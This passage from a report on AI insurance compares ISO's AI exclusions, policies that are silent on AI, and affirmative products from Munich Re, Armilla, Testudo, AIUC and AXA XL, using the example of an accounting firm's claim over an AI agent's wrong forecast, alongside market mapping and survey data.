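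Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know in July how many insurers were using them, as Jergler reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). That will become clear only as customers renew their policies. In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects insurers to adopt the forms quickly but thinks some will hold back, because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when almost every business uses AI.

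### Policies that don't mention AI

For the RAND report that also counted incidents and lawsuits, Romanosky and Robinson read the documents that US insurers file with state regulators through SERFF, a shared electronic system. These filings cover the admitted market, meaning insurers that a state has licensed to sell there.

According to Hinton, RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI, those that cover it and those that are silent, meaning they do neither. The silent group is the largest. RAND found the excluding insurers directly in the filings but identified the silent ones by elimination, partly because nobody had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market. The size of the silent group is therefore inferred. An insurer can also belong to different groups for different types of policy.

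What insurers cover could change quickly because ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. However, RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions.

RAND concludes that an insurer may still pay under a policy that doesn't mention AI, but that a dispute is more likely. The accounting firm has a good case under a professional liability policy of this kind, because its client can sue for negligence whether a person or an AI agent prepared the forecast. But the insurer might argue that the policy covers only the work of people. CSIS reports advice that security chiefs should check how their cyber and technology policies define "user", because the policies may not cover an agent's actions if the word means an employee or contractor.

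Leung and colleagues think silent AI cover raises a harder question than silent cyber cover did. With cyber, the question was usually whether a cyber event had caused a loss claimed under another kind of policy. With AI, the parties may disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used, was a defective product or was incidental. The accounting firm's lawyers could describe the agent in any of these ways. The claim is most likely to be paid if they describe it as a tool, because the accountant's failure to check the forecast is then an ordinary professional mistake.

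Policies that don't mention AI are also risky for insurers, who may owe money for losses they never priced. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells affirmative cover, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover.

RAND also describes how a "legal shock" could make many silent policies expensive at once. A court ruling or enforcement action could make a common use of AI unlawful after thousands of companies have adopted it. For example, if a court decided that accountants must tell clients when AI prepares their figures, clients of many firms could sue over past work. This could happen even if no AI system malfunctioned and the firms all used different models.

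### What affirmative policies pay for

Munich Re's performance cover, aiSure, works much like the guarantee on the invoice-reading model. The seller of an AI system promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise. The price depends on how much customers use the system, and each guarantee has its own limit. Regular performance reports can show Munich Re that several guarantees are starting to fail together.

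This arrangement gives Munich Re a loss it can measure, but it doesn't suit the accounting firm. If the maker guarantees that 95% of the agent's forecasts will be correct, the forecast that cost the client $400,000 could be one of the 5% that the guarantee allows to be wrong.

Armilla sells AI liability cover backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. According to The Stack, the policy pays only if Armilla agrees that the AI performed worse than initially expected, for instance because its error rate rose from 5% to 15%. It therefore probably won't cover a single incident like the accounting claim, even though Armilla's public materials refer to errors by AI models and failures of AI agents.

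If the agent prepares 1,000 forecasts a year and 150 are wrong instead of the expected 50, it may be impossible to tell whether the client's forecast was one of the 100 extra errors or would have been wrong anyway. The policy would have to specify whether it covers every error once performance has declined.

Testudo, which began selling policies through Lloyd's in January 2026, uses a trigger closer to that of ordinary liability insurance. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, its policy covers financial loss that AI outputs cause to others through negligent errors or misstatements, as well as injury, property damage, defamation and accidental disclosure of data. The policy is claims-made, meaning it covers claims made while it is in force. This avoids some of the difficulty of determining when a model began to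 go wrong.

Testudo's policy fits the accounting claim well. Testudo chose to insure companies that use AI from outside vendors, but not the vendors or companies that modify models to build their own products. It also promised customers they wouldn't need long audits, which makes the policy easier to buy but gives Testudo less information about the risks it is insuring.

AXA XL made nearly the opposite choice in 2024 when it added generative AI to its cyber insurance. The addition covers poisoned data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models. CSIS notes that this excludes companies that use services such as ChatGPT, which may be the companies that need cover most. The addition wouldn't help the accounting firm even if the firm had built its own agent, because it doesn't cover wrong figures.

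| Cover | What has to happen | Would it pay the accounting claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI misses an agreed performance level | Not for one wrong forecast |
| Armilla | The AI does worse than initially expected | Only as part of a wider decline |
| Testudo | Someone makes a legal claim over an AI output | Probably |
| AIUC | An AI agent fails, for example by giving false information | Probably, if the agent has AIUC's certificate |
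| AXA XL's addition | Data poisoning, rights infringement or a breach of the AI Act | No |

The last column is a reading of the published descriptions, and the full wording of a policy could change any of the answers.

Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, either of which would easily cover a $400,000 claim. A company whose agent approves thousands of loans or gives medical advice could need much more. AI developers have bought larger amounts. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but it faces copyright lawsuits worth billions.

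Other insurers are adding AI cover to policies that companies already buy. In June 2026 CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines, and in March HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses. For the accounting firm, clear wording in its professional policy might be more useful than a separate AI policy, because if it had two insurers, each could argue that the other should pay.

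### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They compared 55 threats, including hallucination, deepfake fraud and biased decisions, with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products explicitly covered AI risks, six were older types of insurance that might cover them implicitly, and six were exclusions or expected exclusions.

Three people separately gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes. They used AI models to find and check sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

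| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | — |

Leung and colleagues call their figures an upper limit on affirmative cover because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public product description named it, even though the contract might be narrower. They also chose more affirmative products than exclusions, which increases the affirmative share. The 52.7% therefore doesn't mean that insurance covers half of AI risk.

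The map also gives every product equal weight, whatever its sales. ISO's exclusions, which insurers across the US can adopt, get one column, and so does the cover from a new company like Testudo. Leung and colleagues marked just three of the 55 threats as excluded by the ISO forms, because they counted only threats that the wording directly captures. They expect the forms to exclude much more in practice.

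The map is better evidence of how specialized the products are. AIUC's materials cover 44 of the 55 threats and Armilla's cover 30, while Munich Re's performance insurance explicitly covers only 12. Eight products cover hallucination, but none covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when a shared foundation model fails. Seven products cover model drift, although a companion study of 3,054 public incidents recorded no cases of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem in that study.

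Drift rarely makes the news, because a model that slowly gets worse at pricing loans produces no single event to report. An incident database misses such losses, but a product built around measured performance can detect them. The mismatch therefore may not mean that insurers prefer to cover failures that don't happen.

### What customers say they would pay

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly include generative AI.

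An extra 10% in premium can fund a low limit more easily than a high one. If the accounting firm pays $20,000 a year for professional liability cover, it would add $2,000. If each loss is $1 million, that covers the expected claims only if no more than one firm in 500 has a loss each year, and at that rate nothing is left for the insurer's costs or capital. With a $100,000 limit and a claim rate of one in 100, the expected claims are $1,000 per firm, which leaves half the extra premium for costs and capital. The survey therefore fits a market for small amounts of cover better than one for large amounts.

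Some respondents may be willing to pay far more than 10%. Sales data would be better evidence, but AI insurers have published little about their sales.

### What insurers' behavior shows

The exclusions are consistent with the argument that AI failures are harder to insure than cyber risks. Insurers are asking to exclude AI mainly from liability policies, while Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that cyber insurers are still willing to cover deepfake fraud and similar attacks. This matches the distinction between AI failures and AI-enabled attacks. The pattern may not last, however. Leung and colleagues report that cyber insurers were narrowing their wording in 2026.

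But insurers can have good reasons to exclude a risk they could insure. The premium for an old policy doesn't account for a new risk, and an insurer that excludes the risk can sell separate cover for it. Joe Lam argues that exclusions also keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who couldn't exclude AI risks might refuse the customer. Leung and colleagues also treat exclusion as a choice about where to insure a risk, since other insurers cover many of the excluded threats.

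The specialist policies are evidence against the strong claim that nobody can insure AI failures, but they don't show that insurers can do so profitably. When Leung and colleagues wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling affirmative cover for less than two policy years, and no insurer in their survey had published detailed losses. A new insurer could be charging half the premium it needs and not find out until lawsuits are filed.

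Exclusions alongside a few small specialist products are also typical of an early market. Abraham and Sharkey point out in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that cyber insurance began with similarly small amounts of cover. They put the US cyber insurance market alone at $16.6 billion, but that figure matches a forecast for the whole world.

The history of silent cyber cover only partly supports the comparison. Lloyd's waited until after NotPetya to tell its members to state whether their policies covered cyber losses, whereas insurers began filing AI exclusions before any comparable disaster. They may consider AI more dangerous, or they may simply have learned from NotPetya not to wait.

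When ISO removed cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes reports that no admitted AI product fills the gap left by the new exclusions. Many specialist AI policies come from surplus lines insurers, which operate outside the admitted market and may leave customers with less protection if the insurer fails. A large company with a good broker can probably manage this, but a small contractor may not know that its existing policy has changed.

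The low limits on AI cover are weaker evidence than they seem. AIUC's $50 million limit is far below what the largest companies can now buy for cyber risk, but it equals the highest standard cyber limit that Biener and colleagues found in Switzerland for their 2015 study. AI insurers have reached that level much faster than cyber insurers did. However, an advertised limit doesn't show how many customers can get that much cover, or at what price.
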